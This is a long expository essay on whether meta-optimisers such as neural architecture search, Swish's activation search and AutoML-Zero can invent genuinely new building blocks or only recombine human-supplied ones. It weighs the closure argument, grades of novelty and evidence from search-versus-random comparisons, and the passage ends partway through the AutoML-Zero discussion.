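# Can automated machine learning invent new building blocks, or only recombine human-designed ones?

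## What would count as a new building block

Automated machine learning uses programs to do some of the work of designing learning systems. An engineer chooses the layers of a neural network, the rule that adjusts its weights during training, and sometimes the whole learning algorithm. A program can make the same choices by trying many candidates and keeping the ones that score well. A program that produces a learning system, or part of one, in this way is called a meta-optimiser.

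People disagree about how much such programs can achieve. Modern machine learning was assembled by humans from a fairly small stock of building blocks, structures that work as a unit and appear in many designs. Examples include the attention layer, the part of a language model that weighs how much each word bears on every other, and momentum, a term in a training rule that carries over part of the previous step. Sceptics think a meta-optimiser can only rearrange blocks that people have supplied, while others expect it to produce its own. Much of this disagreement is about what counts as "new". It also affects forecasts of recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI system improves the means by which it, or its successor, gets better.

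### Two loops, four supplied parts

Suppose an engineer wants a better rule for training a small network that labels images of handwritten digits. In each round, the network labels a batch of images, the computer calculates the gradient (the direction of weight change that would raise the error fastest), and the training rule converts the gradient into a change in the weights. After a thousand rounds, the engineer measures accuracy on images kept out of training. This process, called the inner loop, trains one model on one task.

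The outer loop sits around it. A second program starts from the rule "step against the gradient, scaled by 0.1", alters it to "do the same, and add 0.9 of the previous step", and trains a fresh network with the altered rule. If accuracy rises from, say, 91% to 93%, the program keeps the altered rule and goes on altering. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) the arrangement appears as one minimisation inside another:

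$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\arg\min_{\theta_i}\ \mathcal{L}_{\omega}(\theta_i, D_{i,\text{train}})\Big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for the weights that the inner loop finds from the training data $D_{i,\text{train}}$ of task $i$, and $\omega$ stands for whatever the outer loop may change, which is the training rule in the digit example. Testing each candidate $\omega$ requires a complete training run. If a run takes a minute, one computer can test 1,440 rules a day, which is why budgets matter so much below.

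A program can have two loops without being inventive. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (2020) acknowledges that, under the usual definition, even randomly trying settings such as the step size could count as meta-learning. Inventiveness depends on the range of things $\omega$ can be, and people fix that range when they supply four parts.

They supply primitives, the operations that the search cannot take apart. In the digit example, these might be the gradient, the previous step, a few constants, addition and multiplication. They also supply rules for joining the primitives, perhaps "any formula with at most ten symbols". The search space is every design that can be built from the primitives under these rules. They also supply a search method, such as "alter the best formula so far at random", and an evaluator, the test that scores each candidate and so determines what the search keeps.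 Here the evaluator is accuracy on the unseen digits.

Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide the field in nearly the same way but treat the search space as one item. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) applies the same three-way division to programs built around language models. Splitting the search space in two is useful because either half can restrict the search on its own. For example, a designer can supply very simple operations but allow them to join in only one or two patterns.

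Building good human ideas into a search space makes it smaller and richer in good designs. It also introduces what Elsken and colleagues call a human bias, which may keep the search from finding building blocks beyond current human knowledge. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a later survey with the same main title as theirs, describes this as a trade-off. Making many decisions by hand makes the search easy, while a large space of more primitive parts takes longer to search but leaves open the possibility of truly novel designs. The survey's example of a popular space, NAS-Bench-101, was inspired by ResNet and Inception, two image networks designed by people. At the other extreme, AutoML-Zero evolved learning algorithms from elementary mathematics.

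### The closure argument

Sceptics argue that a search only recombines what people put into its search space, because people defined that space and every design the search returns lies within it.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, prove a version of this for systems that learn from their own discoveries. In their model, a generator proposes candidates, a verifier accepts or rejects them, and the accepted ones are stored and used to retrain the generator. The generator's support is the set of candidates to which it gives non-zero probability. If retraining never adds anything to the support, then every valid discovery the system makes, however many rounds it runs, lies in the support of the initial generator. This follows by induction, since no round can propose anything that the round before it could not.

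The argument that automated search only recombines the operations it is given is sound, but it applies equally to people, so it doesn't show a limit specific to machines. Every English novel is an arrangement of a few dozen letters and punctuation marks. An attention layer consists of multiplications, additions, exponentials and a division, all centuries old, yet people still consider it an invention.

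The argument that a search can find nothing outside its search space does not rule out any algorithm if the space is large enough to contain them all. *AI Programmer* (2017) describes a system that breeds programs by random alteration and selection, in a language of eight instructions. According to the paper, that language is Turing complete, so with unlimited time and memory it can express any task that a computer can carry out. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* makes a similar claim for agents written in ordinary code, where a search "theoretically enables" the discovery of any possible building block.

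A search within a realistic budget can reach only some of the programs that the eight-instruction language can theoretically express. There are $8^{20}$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$, possible programs of only twenty instructions, and programs that short do not do much in so bare a language. The question is therefore what a search can reach within its budget. Avestimehr and colleagues reach the same conclusion. A neural generator gives almost every output some tiny probability, so its literal support is nearly everything. They suggest looking instead at "effective support", the candidates it has a non-negligible chance of producing with the computing power available.

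Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, had drawn the distinction twenty years earlier. He separates the rules that define a space, the rules for searching it, and the rules for evaluating what the search finds. A design can therefore satisfy the rules that define a space and still be beyond the reach of a particular search method. For example, an expert organist and a first-year harmony student work under the same rules for a Bach chorale, but the organist reaches harmonisations that the student does not.

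Two further results in *NOVA* show how strongly a system's reach depends on its method. First, if each retraining favours candidates already in the store, and nothing pulls the generator back towards its original distribution, the odds of generating an undiscovered candidate rather than an accepted one shrink exponentially over successive rounds. They can shrink so fast that a candidate that was possible at the start has a real chance of never appearing. Second, if the candidates' chances of turning up fall off as a power law with exponent $\alpha$ greater than 1, the effort needed to find $D$ distinct valid items grows as $D^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, twice as many discoveries take four times as much effort. These are theorems about a simplified model which, as Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge, does not represent the full dynamics of training a network. They still make it hard to infer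 anything about practice from the size of a search space.

It can be hard to list all the supplied parts. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden (2009) recounts an experiment at the University of Sussex in which a team evolved oscillator circuits in real hardware. The winning circuit was a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on the antenna-like properties of printed circuit boards, the order in which the team had set some switches, and a soldering iron that someone had left plugged in. Nobody had listed an antenna among the primitives. The closure argument still holds, since the circuit board could act as an antenna all along, but the search space was larger than its designers had in mind. A similar problem arises when a language model writes the candidates. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*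 counts the existing expertise that such models bring to the search as an advantage, and that expertise appears on no list of primitives.

### Grades of novelty

If everything is a recombination in the trivial sense, the useful distinctions lie among recombinations.

The most modest result is a new arrangement, which is an untried combination of supplied parts used on one task. An example is a formula that trains the digit network slightly better but does nothing elsewhere. The altered rule in the example above, "Add 0.9 of the previous step", is momentum, which engineers had used for decades, so it would be a rediscovery if the search found it without being given it. A new component is a structure made of the supplied primitives that is absent from earlier human work and proves useful across many tasks. A change to the language or the evaluator goes further, because the system alters the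 primitives and joining rules it will use in its next search, or the test it will use to judge the results.

Rediscovery deserves more credit than it usually gets, but also closer scrutiny, because its value depends on how far the result goes beyond what people supplied. Boden separates ideas that are new to whoever has them (P-creative, for psychological) from ideas that nobody has had before (H-creative, for historical). A rediscovery is only P-creative, but it is good evidence of reach because the search found something people already know to be valuable. Her example is BACON, a family of programs that recovered Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from the historical data. The programmers had told the programs to look for mathematical relationships, trying the simplest first, and had cleaned the data for the earliest version. Critics objected that the great step had been to ask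 whether mathematics describes such events at all, and that the programmers had built this step into the programs.

Boden also divides creativity into three types by process. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. Exploratory creativity searches the possibilities that a set of rules allows and finds ones nobody had found before. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Chemists once assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out rings. Kekulé dropped that rule when he proposed that benzene is a ring, and this opened up aromatic chemistry.

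These kinds of creativity correspond only loosely to the grades above, and transformation does not necessarily rank highest. A meta-optimiser working in a fixed space is exploring, in Boden's sense, whether it returns a one-off arrangement or a widely adopted component. She insists that even great scientists mostly explore. Wiggins goes further, arguing that a change of rules might add only one dull design, while a search under unchanged rules might find one that is enormously valuable and very hard to reach.

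Wiggins also argues that transformation is exploration one level up, a search through possible rule sets. A closure argument then applies at the higher level too, since a program that rewrites its own rules must use other rules to do so. Boden replies that the two still differ, because only transformation changes any of the space's initial rules. But she grants that there is no clean line between them, since any rule change, however trivial, permits structures that were impossible before. Someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. Asking whether a system changed its own search space is therefore a weak test, and it would be better to measure the benefit of the change.

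### A criterion for new primitives

Cao and Yang (2026) offer such a measure in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, based on the idea that a good abstraction makes descriptions shorter. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the language in which a system writes solutions, and let $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find, or infinity if it finds none. Adding a primitive $\pi$ gives the language $\mathcal{L}'$. Cao and Yang call the addition generative for a family of tasks $F$ when it meets two conditions.

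$$\text{(i)}\quad L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) \;<\; \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$$

$$\text{(ii)}\quad L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f) = \infty \ \text{ but } \ L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \infty \ \text{ for some class of tasks in } F$$

Under (i), the primitive must shorten the solutions across the family by more in total than the length of its own definition. This excludes a primitive that only names the solution to a single problem. Under (ii), it must make some tasks solvable within a budget that was previously too small for them.

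Read literally, the two conditions interfere with each other. If (ii) holds, at least one task had infinite length beforehand, so the "before" total in (i) is infinite and any finite "after" total is smaller, even if the primitive is wasteful. If any task in the family stays unsolved afterwards, both totals are infinite, and even a good primitive fails (i). Computing (i) only over tasks that the system could already solve, and using (ii) for the rest, fixes both problems.

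For example, a language with 100 choices for each instruction has $100^8 = 10^{16}$ programs of eight instructions and $100^9 = 10^{18}$ programs of nine. A search that can test $10^{17}$ programs can therefore cover every program of eight instructions, but not every program of nine.

Suppose the search has solved twenty tasks with eight instructions each, 160 in total, and the same five-instruction fragment occurs once in every solution. Adding the fragment to the library, the set of building blocks available to the search, lets a single instruction call it. Each solution then needs only four instructions, the call and the three outside the fragment. The twenty solutions take 80 instructions and defining the fragment takes 5, so the total falls from 160 to 85 and (i) holds by a wide margin.

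The next task's shortest solution has twelve instructions, including those in the fragment. Without the call, there are $100^{12} = 10^{24}$ programs of that length, ten million times the search budget. With the call, the solution has eight instructions, each with 101 choices, which gives $101^8$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{16}$, programs. This is within the budget, so (ii) holds as well.

Every program stayed within the search space, because anyone can replace the call with its five instructions and get back a program in the old language. The closure argument holds at every step, yet a hopeless task became feasible.

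Each library entry also adds an option at every instruction, even in tasks that don't need it. In this example, the library has room for 33 extra calls. With a 34th, there are $134^8$ programs of eight instructions, slightly more than $10^{17}$, and the search can no longer cover all programs of that length, as it could at the start. A library that only grows will eventually make the search impractical, so Cao and Yang want systems to discard primitives that are no longer worth keeping.

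Whether a primitive counts as generative also depends on the search budget. A search that can try $10^{25}$ programs could solve the twelve-instruction task without the fragment, so the same primitive can be generative for a small laboratory and merely convenient for one with far more compute. The result depends on the choice of tasks too. Fanelli (2026), in *The next Fourier transform*, a study of conceptual revolutions in mathematics, faces a similar problem when measuring how many problems an innovation affects. He argues that the family of problems should be fixed independently of the innovation, since otherwise one can inflate its breadth by picking only problems already known to benefit. The tasks used to test a primitive should be chosen independently for the same reason. The criterion also doesn't test whether a primitive is new. Momentum would easily pass, so a generative primitive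 can still be a rediscovery.

### Inventing a block and knowing its worth

Cao and Yang use the criterion to describe two shortfalls in current systems. One, the vocabulary gap, is the difficulty of inventing new primitives and keeping them for reuse, rather than recombining primitives supplied from outside. They imagine showing five apples, seven chairs and three people to a model with no exposure to mathematics. They say no current system would form the concept of number and keep using it, but they report no experiment and describe their framework as mainly diagnostic and conceptual. They accept that machines can invent and reuse primitives within limits, citing DreamCoder, a program that adds to its own library but works in formal languages on a fixed range of tasks.

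The verifier gap is the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping. In the mild form, a standard of success exists but the result is slow or expensive to get, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In the severe form, the current evaluator cannot measure the primitive's value because the tasks that would show it do not exist yet or cannot even be stated in the current language. On this account, later theories and technologies showed that entropy was worth keeping.

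The arithmetic above shows a mild version of this problem. There are only $100^5 = 10^{10}$ possible five-instruction fragments, so generating the right one is trivial. But the fragment solves no task by itself, so an evaluator that scores finished solutions would give it no credit. Someone would discover its value only by noticing that it recurs in solved tasks, or by adding it to the language and running the whole search again. The digit example has the same weakness, because a training rule that does poorly on a tiny network but extremely well on a very large one would score badly and be discarded without anyone learning that it works at the larger size.

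The verifier gap looks like the harder of the two problems for meta-optimisers, because a faster computer generates more candidates but doesn't improve the test used to judge them. Cao and Yang point out that human scientists cope partly because many of them follow their curiosity into ideas that look useless at the time, some of which later prove useful. Other researchers do much the same for a structure found by automated search when they try it on problems its designers never tested, then keep using it or drop it.

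Four questions apply to each meta-optimiser. What did people supply, including the evaluator and any knowledge that came with a language model? What did the system produce, described by its structure as well as its score? Was the output new, and if so, was it an arrangement for one task, a component with wider use, or a change to the system's own language or evaluator? Has anyone reused it on tasks other than those used to select it?

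## Neural architecture search, which picks from human-designed layers

Neural architecture search chooses a network's layers and the connections between them. In most versions, it picks from a list of ready-made layers that people supply. That makes it the easiest place to test the sceptics' claim that a meta-optimiser only rearranges what it is given.

### Zoph and Le's controller

Most image networks are stacks of convolutional layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches them. A string of numbers can describe such a stack. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained a second network, the controller, to write these strings. For images, they used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes.

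The controller starts with the first layer, picking a filter height from 1, 3, 5 and 7, a width from the same values, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It draws each pick from a probability distribution, and each pick feeds into the next. The controller also chooses which earlier layers send their output to the current one, so it can create skip connections, which bypass the layers in between. It repeats this for each layer up to a preset depth. The computer then builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through the data, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 images kept out of training.

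That accuracy, cubed, is the reward. Each trained network $A$ then pushes the controller's weights $w$ in the direction

$$\Delta w \;\propto\; (R_A - b)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(A)$$

where $R_A$ is the network's reward, $b$ is a running average of earlier results, and $p_w(A)$ is the probability that the controller writes $A$, which is the product of the probabilities of its separate choices. The computer averages these pushes over a batch of networks. A network that beats the average makes every choice that led to it more likely next time, and a network that falls short makes them less likely.

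With 64 options for each layer's filters, a 15-layer network can take $64^{15}$, or about $10^{27}$, forms even before counting skip connections. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). The best 15-layer design misclassified 5.50% of the test images. Letting the controller also choose strides, the distance a filter moves at each step, enlarged the search space and raised the error slightly, to 6.01%. Allowing pooling layers, which shrink the image, at two fixed depths lowered the error to 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered it to 3.65%. Two versions of DenseNet, a family of human-designed networks, had reached 3.74% and 3.46%.

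So the headline figure of 3.65% resulted partly from manual work. The network itself also relied heavily on human ideas. Skip connections were already standard in human designs such as ResNet, and removing them from the 15-layer design raised its error from 5.50% to 7.97%. The controller could propose them because Zoph and Le had built in a mechanism for doing so.

The same method also designed a recurrent cell, the unit that language models of the time applied to each word in turn. The controller labelled each node of a small tree with "add" or "multiply" and one of four standard functions. This gave about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible cells, of which it tried 15,000. The best one reached a perplexity of 62.4 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, against 66.0 for the previous best model. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The cell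 also beat the LSTM, the usual human-designed cell, at predicting single characters, and slightly improved a translation system built for LSTMs.

The cell was useful on tasks other than the one used to select it, which is some evidence that it is a new component. But its first few steps closely resemble an LSTM's, and Zoph and Le had supplied the LSTM's separate memory variable.

### Thirteen operations, then three

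The result started the modern revival of the field, according to the 2023 survey *Neural Architecture Search*, but few laboratories had the computing resources to repeat it. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) reduced the computation by searching only for a cell, a small module that they stacked many times in a pattern they had fixed in advance. A cell found on small images can be reused on large ones by changing the number of copies. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days, or 2,000 GPU-days, compared with the 22,400 they report for the earlier work.

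In the NASNet search space, each cell consists of five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two inputs from the outputs of the two preceding cells and the blocks already built. It picks an operation for each input, then chooses whether to add the two results or concatenate them. It designs two cells, one that keeps the image size and one that halves the height and width.

The list has thirteen operations: eight varieties of convolution, four of pooling, and the identity, which passes its input through unchanged. Zoph and colleagues chose them "based on their prevalence in the CNN literature", so an image researcher in 2017 would have recognised all of them. Multiplying out the choices gives about $2 \times 10^{18}$ ways to specify one cell and $5 \times 10^{36}$ for the pair, although many of these describe the same network.

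The best cell still reached 2.40% error on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the previous record of 2.56%. Stacked into a larger network and trained from scratch on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection, it classified 82.7% of images correctly. That was 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design and equal to an unpublished one that needed nearly twice the computation. The cell also improved a system for locating objects in photographs. Nobody had designed this cell before, and it worked on three image tasks, so its wiring is arguably new, though its parts and the network's overall plan are not.

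NAS-Bench-101 is a table of every network in a search space small enough to test completely, which makes it easier to see how a list of operations limits the result. Each cell in this space has at most seven vertices and nine edges. As *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020) explains, the input and output take up two of the vertices, which leaves up to five for operations, and each of these must be a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution or a 3×3 max-pooling. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) reports that 423,624 distinct networks remain once duplicates are removed. Each was trained on CIFAR-10 three times at each of four training lengths.

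The best possible result of a search in this space is therefore known before the search begins. Even a perfect search method can only return the top row of the table, and no method can return an attention layer, however long it runs. *DAS* (2022) notes that the best accuracy in the table is much lower than that of networks found by searches in larger spaces.

### How much the search itself contributed

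When people supply the parts and the plan, comparing the search with random search in the same space shows how much the search method contributes. Zoph and colleagues made this comparison and found that their controller's best network beat the best random one by over a percentage point after a short training run. They also acknowledged that random search did reasonably well, which they took as a sign of a well-constructed space. In a similar comparison by another group, which Elsken and colleagues report in *Neural Architecture Search*, random search ended at about 4% error on CIFAR-10, while reinforcement learning and evolution both ended at about 3.5%.

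Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, argued that many such controls had been too weak. DARTS, a leading method that blends all the candidate operations and adjusts the blend by gradient descent, had been compared with only 8 random networks on the Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search roughly as much computing time as DARTS used. One version stopped training unpromising networks early, which let it try over 300 designs on the Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10. The other made all candidates share one set of weights, which cut the time needed to score a CIFAR-10 candidate from about four hours of full training to under a minute.

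| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |

Random search with shared weights was the best search method on text and came close to the best on images. I would not rely much on the exact ranking, because repeating its text search with new random seeds gave a score of 56.5 (lower is better), worse than both of the other methods. A human-designed variant of the LSTM had already reached 54.4, better than every searched cell in the comparison.

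Li and Talwalkar also found that the evaluator was unreliable. They trained the winners of four DARTS runs for 100 passes through the data and then for 600. The network that ranked first after 100 passes ranked last after 600. A search that relies on short training runs may be selecting networks largely by chance.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, set an even lower bar. Random search tries many designs and keeps the best, whereas random sampling draws one design and accepts it, a distinction that *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) sets out. Yang and colleagues compared eight search methods with random sampling, on five image datasets. For each method and dataset they drew eight networks at random from the method's own space, ran the search eight times, and trained both groups in the same way. They then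 computed the relative improvement,

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{Acc_m - Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched networks and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. In 13 of the 40 comparisons the searched networks were worse than the random ones. The largest gain was 2.87%, and only one method, PDARTS, came out ahead on all five datasets. On CIFAR-10, where most of the methods had been tuned, no gain reached 1%.

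Networks in the DARTS search space differ little in accuracy. When Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random networks from the space, the worst scored 96.18% on CIFAR-10 and the best 97.56%, with an average of 97.03%. Retraining a network with another random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to reshuffle much of the ranking. Changing the training procedure changed accuracy by more than three points. When they trained eight random networks with every available trick, one reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result.

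### Why a rich space flatters the search

Suppose one design in ten is good enough to match the record. Thirty random draws will then include at least one such design with probability $1 - 0.9^{30}$, or about 96%, so a method that tries thirty designs and keeps the best will usually look successful even if it chooses them at random. If only one design in a million is good enough, thirty random draws succeed about three times in 100,000, so a method that succeeds regularly must be choosing designs better than chance.

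People had already done the hard part by excluding nearly all the bad designs from the DARTS search space, though the search was credited with the result. The networks are no worse for this, but their accuracy is weak evidence about whether a program can invent. Better evidence would come from a space where good designs are rare, such as AutoML-Zero's space of elementary mathematical operations.

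These tests are limited because Yang and colleagues included only methods that could search CIFAR-10 in under four GPU-days, and six of the eight were variants of DARTS. They did not rerun the compute-intensive controllers of Zoph and his co-workers, which had a larger advantage over random search. The evidence suggests that search usually improves results in these spaces, but rarely by much.

### Loosening the list

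These results seem to strengthen Elsken and colleagues' complaint that human bias in the search space may exclude unknown building blocks, but Yang and colleagues concluded that the hand-designed structure around the operations mattered more than the operations themselves. When they replaced the DARTS operations with a deliberately inferior set of plain convolutions and max-pooling, average accuracy shifted by only 0.18 points. The experiment swapped familiar convolutions for other familiar convolutions, so it can't show how useful an operation nobody has thought of would be.

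Researchers have loosened the limits on the search space in several ways. AutoSpace (2021), for example, evolves the search space by assembling a set of promising cells, from which an ordinary search then picks. People still choose the operations that go into those cells, so the method still combines human-designed parts, though smaller ones than whole cells.

The Evolved Transformer, from 2019, applied evolutionary search to the transformer, the attention-based design behind modern language models. According to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020), its search space combined self-attention with convolutions. The search found that running these two existing, human-designed components side by side could produce better translations than attention alone.

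*Primer* (2021) searched at a lower level, over the basic operations that make up a transformer's program. Two changes account for most of its gains. One adds a small convolution to the projections inside the attention layer. The other, which was the most effective, squares the output of ReLU. ReLU, $\max(x, 0)$, sets negative numbers to zero and is the usual choice of activation function, the simple function that a network applies to each number between its layers.

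The squared ReLU that the search found is simple, and it is a special case of a known gated layer called ReGLU. ReGLU multiplies one transformed copy of its input by the ReLU of another, giving $(xU) \odot \max(xV, 0)$, where $U$ and $V$ are weight matrices and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If both matrices equal $W$, this becomes $(xW) \odot \max(xW, 0)$, which is the squared ReLU of $xW$. In Primer's experiments, though, the special case worked better than the general gated layers, which the algebra gives no reason to expect, so I'd call it a modest new component.

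The most ambitious alternative is einspace, a grammar that builds whole networks from fundamental operations. It can express a huge range of architectures, including many that people have never tried. A follow-up, *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (2026), extends it to models that generate a sequence one item at a time. Such models often rely on recurrence, a memory updated at each step. The extension supplies two ready-made forms of recurrence, although in principle the grammar could have assembled it from smaller parts. One of the two is the complete "selective scan" from Mamba, a 2023 sequence model.

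The paper acknowledges that this breaks einspace's founding principle. The reason was practical, since the ready-made forms guarantee that a computer can process the whole sequence in parallel during training, which would otherwise be slow. The results still varied considerably between runs, especially on the harder setting. The human-designed block came back more because of the training budget than because of how the space was defined. The space could express recurrence built from scratch, but a search that has to train every candidate was impractical with designs that train slowly.

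### Swish, a discovery that people had already made

Activation functions make a good test because they are small enough to compare exactly. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) built candidates from a unit that applies one function to each of two inputs and then combines the results. They listed ten ways to combine two values and 25 functions of one variable, such as $x^2$, $\sin x$ and the sigmoid $\sigma(x)$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With the full lists, a single unit gives $25 \times 25 \times 10 = 6{,}250$ combinations, few enough to try them all. For larger formulas, they used a controller like Zoph and Le's. They evaluated candidates with a small image network trained on CIFAR-10.

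The winner, which they named Swish, was

$$f(x) = x \cdot \sigma(\beta x)$$

where $\beta$ is either fixed or learned. In larger networks it beat ReLU on all nine models tested. On ImageNet it added 0.9 percentage points to the accuracy of a small NASNet model and 0.6 to that of a human-designed network. Improvements of that size are hard to come by, and the change takes one line of code.

But Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledge that with $\beta = 1$, Swish is identical to the sigmoid-weighted linear unit, which Elfwing and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning. It also resembles GELU, another human design from 2016. The learnable $\beta$ was new but added little. On one CIFAR-10 network, the fixed version scored 94.7% and the learnable version 94.5%, and when a NASNet model learned its own values, they clustered around 1.

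Swish is a rediscovery, and humans had already supplied most of its formula. One of the ten functions the search could use to combine two values was $\sigma(x_1) \cdot x_2$, which gives Swish with $\beta = 1$ when both inputs are $x$. The search contributed by ranking candidates and picking this formula out of thousands. The tests that followed showed that a function proposed for reinforcement learning was a good general replacement for ReLU.

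The same search also found stranger functions, which are better evidence of originality. One was $\cos(x) - x$, which beat ReLU on one of the three larger CIFAR-10 networks and lost on the other two. Ramachandran and colleagues thought periodic functions deserved more study, but they focused on Swish because it performed more consistently across models.

### What practitioners kept

The small parts found by these searches have lasted better than the whole designs. Meta's Llama language models use a gated layer built on Swish, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 uses squared ReLU. Llama fixes $\beta$ at 1, so the most widely used product of these searches is the version of Swish that people had already proposed before the search. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) still credits Swish as the first activation function found by automated search, which is a fair description of how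 it got its name and became popular.

Among whole networks, EfficientNet, an image model whose base version came from a search over existing mobile-sized blocks, was popular for some years. Zoph and Le's recurrent cell was added to Google's machine-learning library, TensorFlow, as NASCell, but lost its main use when language models moved from recurrent cells to transformers, which people designed. The Evolved Transformer didn't replace the original transformer either. A searched cell is tied to a particular style of network and falls out of use when that style does, whereas an activation function works in almost any network.

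Research on the fixed spaces continues. *Variation Matters* (2025) studies how to rank networks before training, which would greatly reduce the computation needed to evaluate them. It tests its method on NAS-Bench-201, a table of designs with six connections and five possible operations for each, or $5^6 = 15{,}625$ in total. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* uses both tables to test a general method for optimising discrete choices. A closed list helps here because anyone can check how close a search came to the best entry. Researchers looking for new architectures have moved towards open grammars like einspace and language-model agents that write networks directly as code.

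## AutoML-Zero and Lion, evolved from elementary mathematics

Random search does well on architecture spaces because people have already filled them with good designs. A harder test is to give the search only elementary mathematics and have it write the whole learning algorithm. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) ran this test at Google. Three of the four researchers later helped evolve Lion, a training rule, from a much richer starting point.

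### Programs built from school mathematics

An AutoML-Zero program works on a small memory of scalars, vectors and matrices. Each instruction reads from memory, applies one operation and writes the result back. The program has three functions. Setup runs once and fills the memory with starting values. Predict receives the features of one example, such as the pixels of an image, and writes a prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn then receives the correct label and can change anything in memory.

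People wrote the loop that calls these functions. It runs Setup, alternates Predict and Learn over the training examples, then runs Predict alone on fresh examples to get a score. The program must supply everything else, including the model, its starting weights and the rule that changes them.

The search can choose from 65 operations, which Real and colleagues picked by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The operations include arithmetic, trigonometry, matrix multiplication, averages and random numbers. The researchers left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts, so a program that uses gradients has to build them from these operations. The list still suits neural networks rather well. It includes the maximum of two vectors, which gives ReLU when one of them is zero, and the Heaviside function (1 for positive numbers, 0 for negative ones), which is the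 derivative of ReLU.

The search starts with a population of empty programs, usually between 100 and 1,000. Each cycle removes the oldest program, draws ten at random, copies the best one and makes a random change to the copy. The change may insert or delete an instruction, rewrite a whole function at random, or alter one argument of an instruction. In an illustration by Real and colleagues, the best program's Learn function has a line that subtracts the prediction from the label, and the mutation deletes this line from the copy. The copy can no longer compute its error, so it is probably worse than its parent. Because each cycle removes the oldest program, one that scored well by luck has no lasting effect on the population unless its descendants also score well.

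Useful changes are rare, so the search has to try many programs quickly. AutoML-Zero used tiny tasks and recognised programs that behave identically, which let it get through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core.

### An evolved form of backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network, works backwards from the error in the prediction to find how much each weight contributed. AutoML-Zero found a version of backpropagation on artificial data, which Real and colleagues labelled using "teacher" networks, each with two layers and random weights. When the search scored programs on a single teacher, the winning program had that teacher's weights written into its code. With many teachers, such as a hundred, no single set of weights could match them all, and the search produced a program that learns the weights.

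Here is the program with its variables renamed. The input is $x$, the correct label is $y$, and $\odot$ again multiplies entry by entry.

| Function | Instruction | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | $W \leftarrow$ tiny random numbers | Starts the first layer's weights |
| Setup | $\eta \leftarrow 4.1$ | Sets the step size |
| Setup | $u \leftarrow$ small random numbers | Starts the second layer's weights |
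| Predict | $h \leftarrow Wx$ | Applies the first layer |
| Predict | $r \leftarrow \max(0, h)$ | Applies ReLU |
| Predict | $p \leftarrow r \cdot u$ | Applies the second layer to get the prediction |
| Learn | $a \leftarrow 1$ where $h$ is positive, else 0 | Marks the units that ReLU let through |
| Learn | $e \leftarrow y - p$ | Finds the error |
| Learn | $c \leftarrow \eta e$ | Scales the error by the step size |
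| Learn | $d \leftarrow c\,a$ | Gives the scaled error to each active unit |
| Learn | $q \leftarrow d \odot u$ | Multiplies it by the unit's effect on the prediction |
| Learn | $M \leftarrow q\,x^\top$ | Finds the change for every first-layer weight |
| Learn | $W \leftarrow W + M$ | Updates the first layer |
| Learn | $u \leftarrow u + d$ | Updates the second layer |

This example uses a network with one input and one unit, where $x = 4$, $W = 0.5$, $u = 0.3$ and $y = 1$, and a step size of 0.1 to keep the numbers small. Predict gives $h = r = 2$ and $p = 0.6$. In Learn, the error is 0.4, so $c$ and $d$ are both 0.04, $q$ is 0.012 and $M$ is 0.048. The weights become $W = 0.548$ and $u = 0.34$, and the next prediction for this input is about 0.75, which is closer to the target of 1.

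The first layer's update is exactly what calculus gives, but the second layer's is not. True gradient descent would change $u$ by $c\,r$, or 0.08 here, whereas the evolved program changes it by $c\,a$, or 0.04. The program's update depends on whether the unit fired, but not on how strongly. Since $r$ is positive wherever $a$ is 1, the update still goes in the right direction, and that was enough for the program to win.

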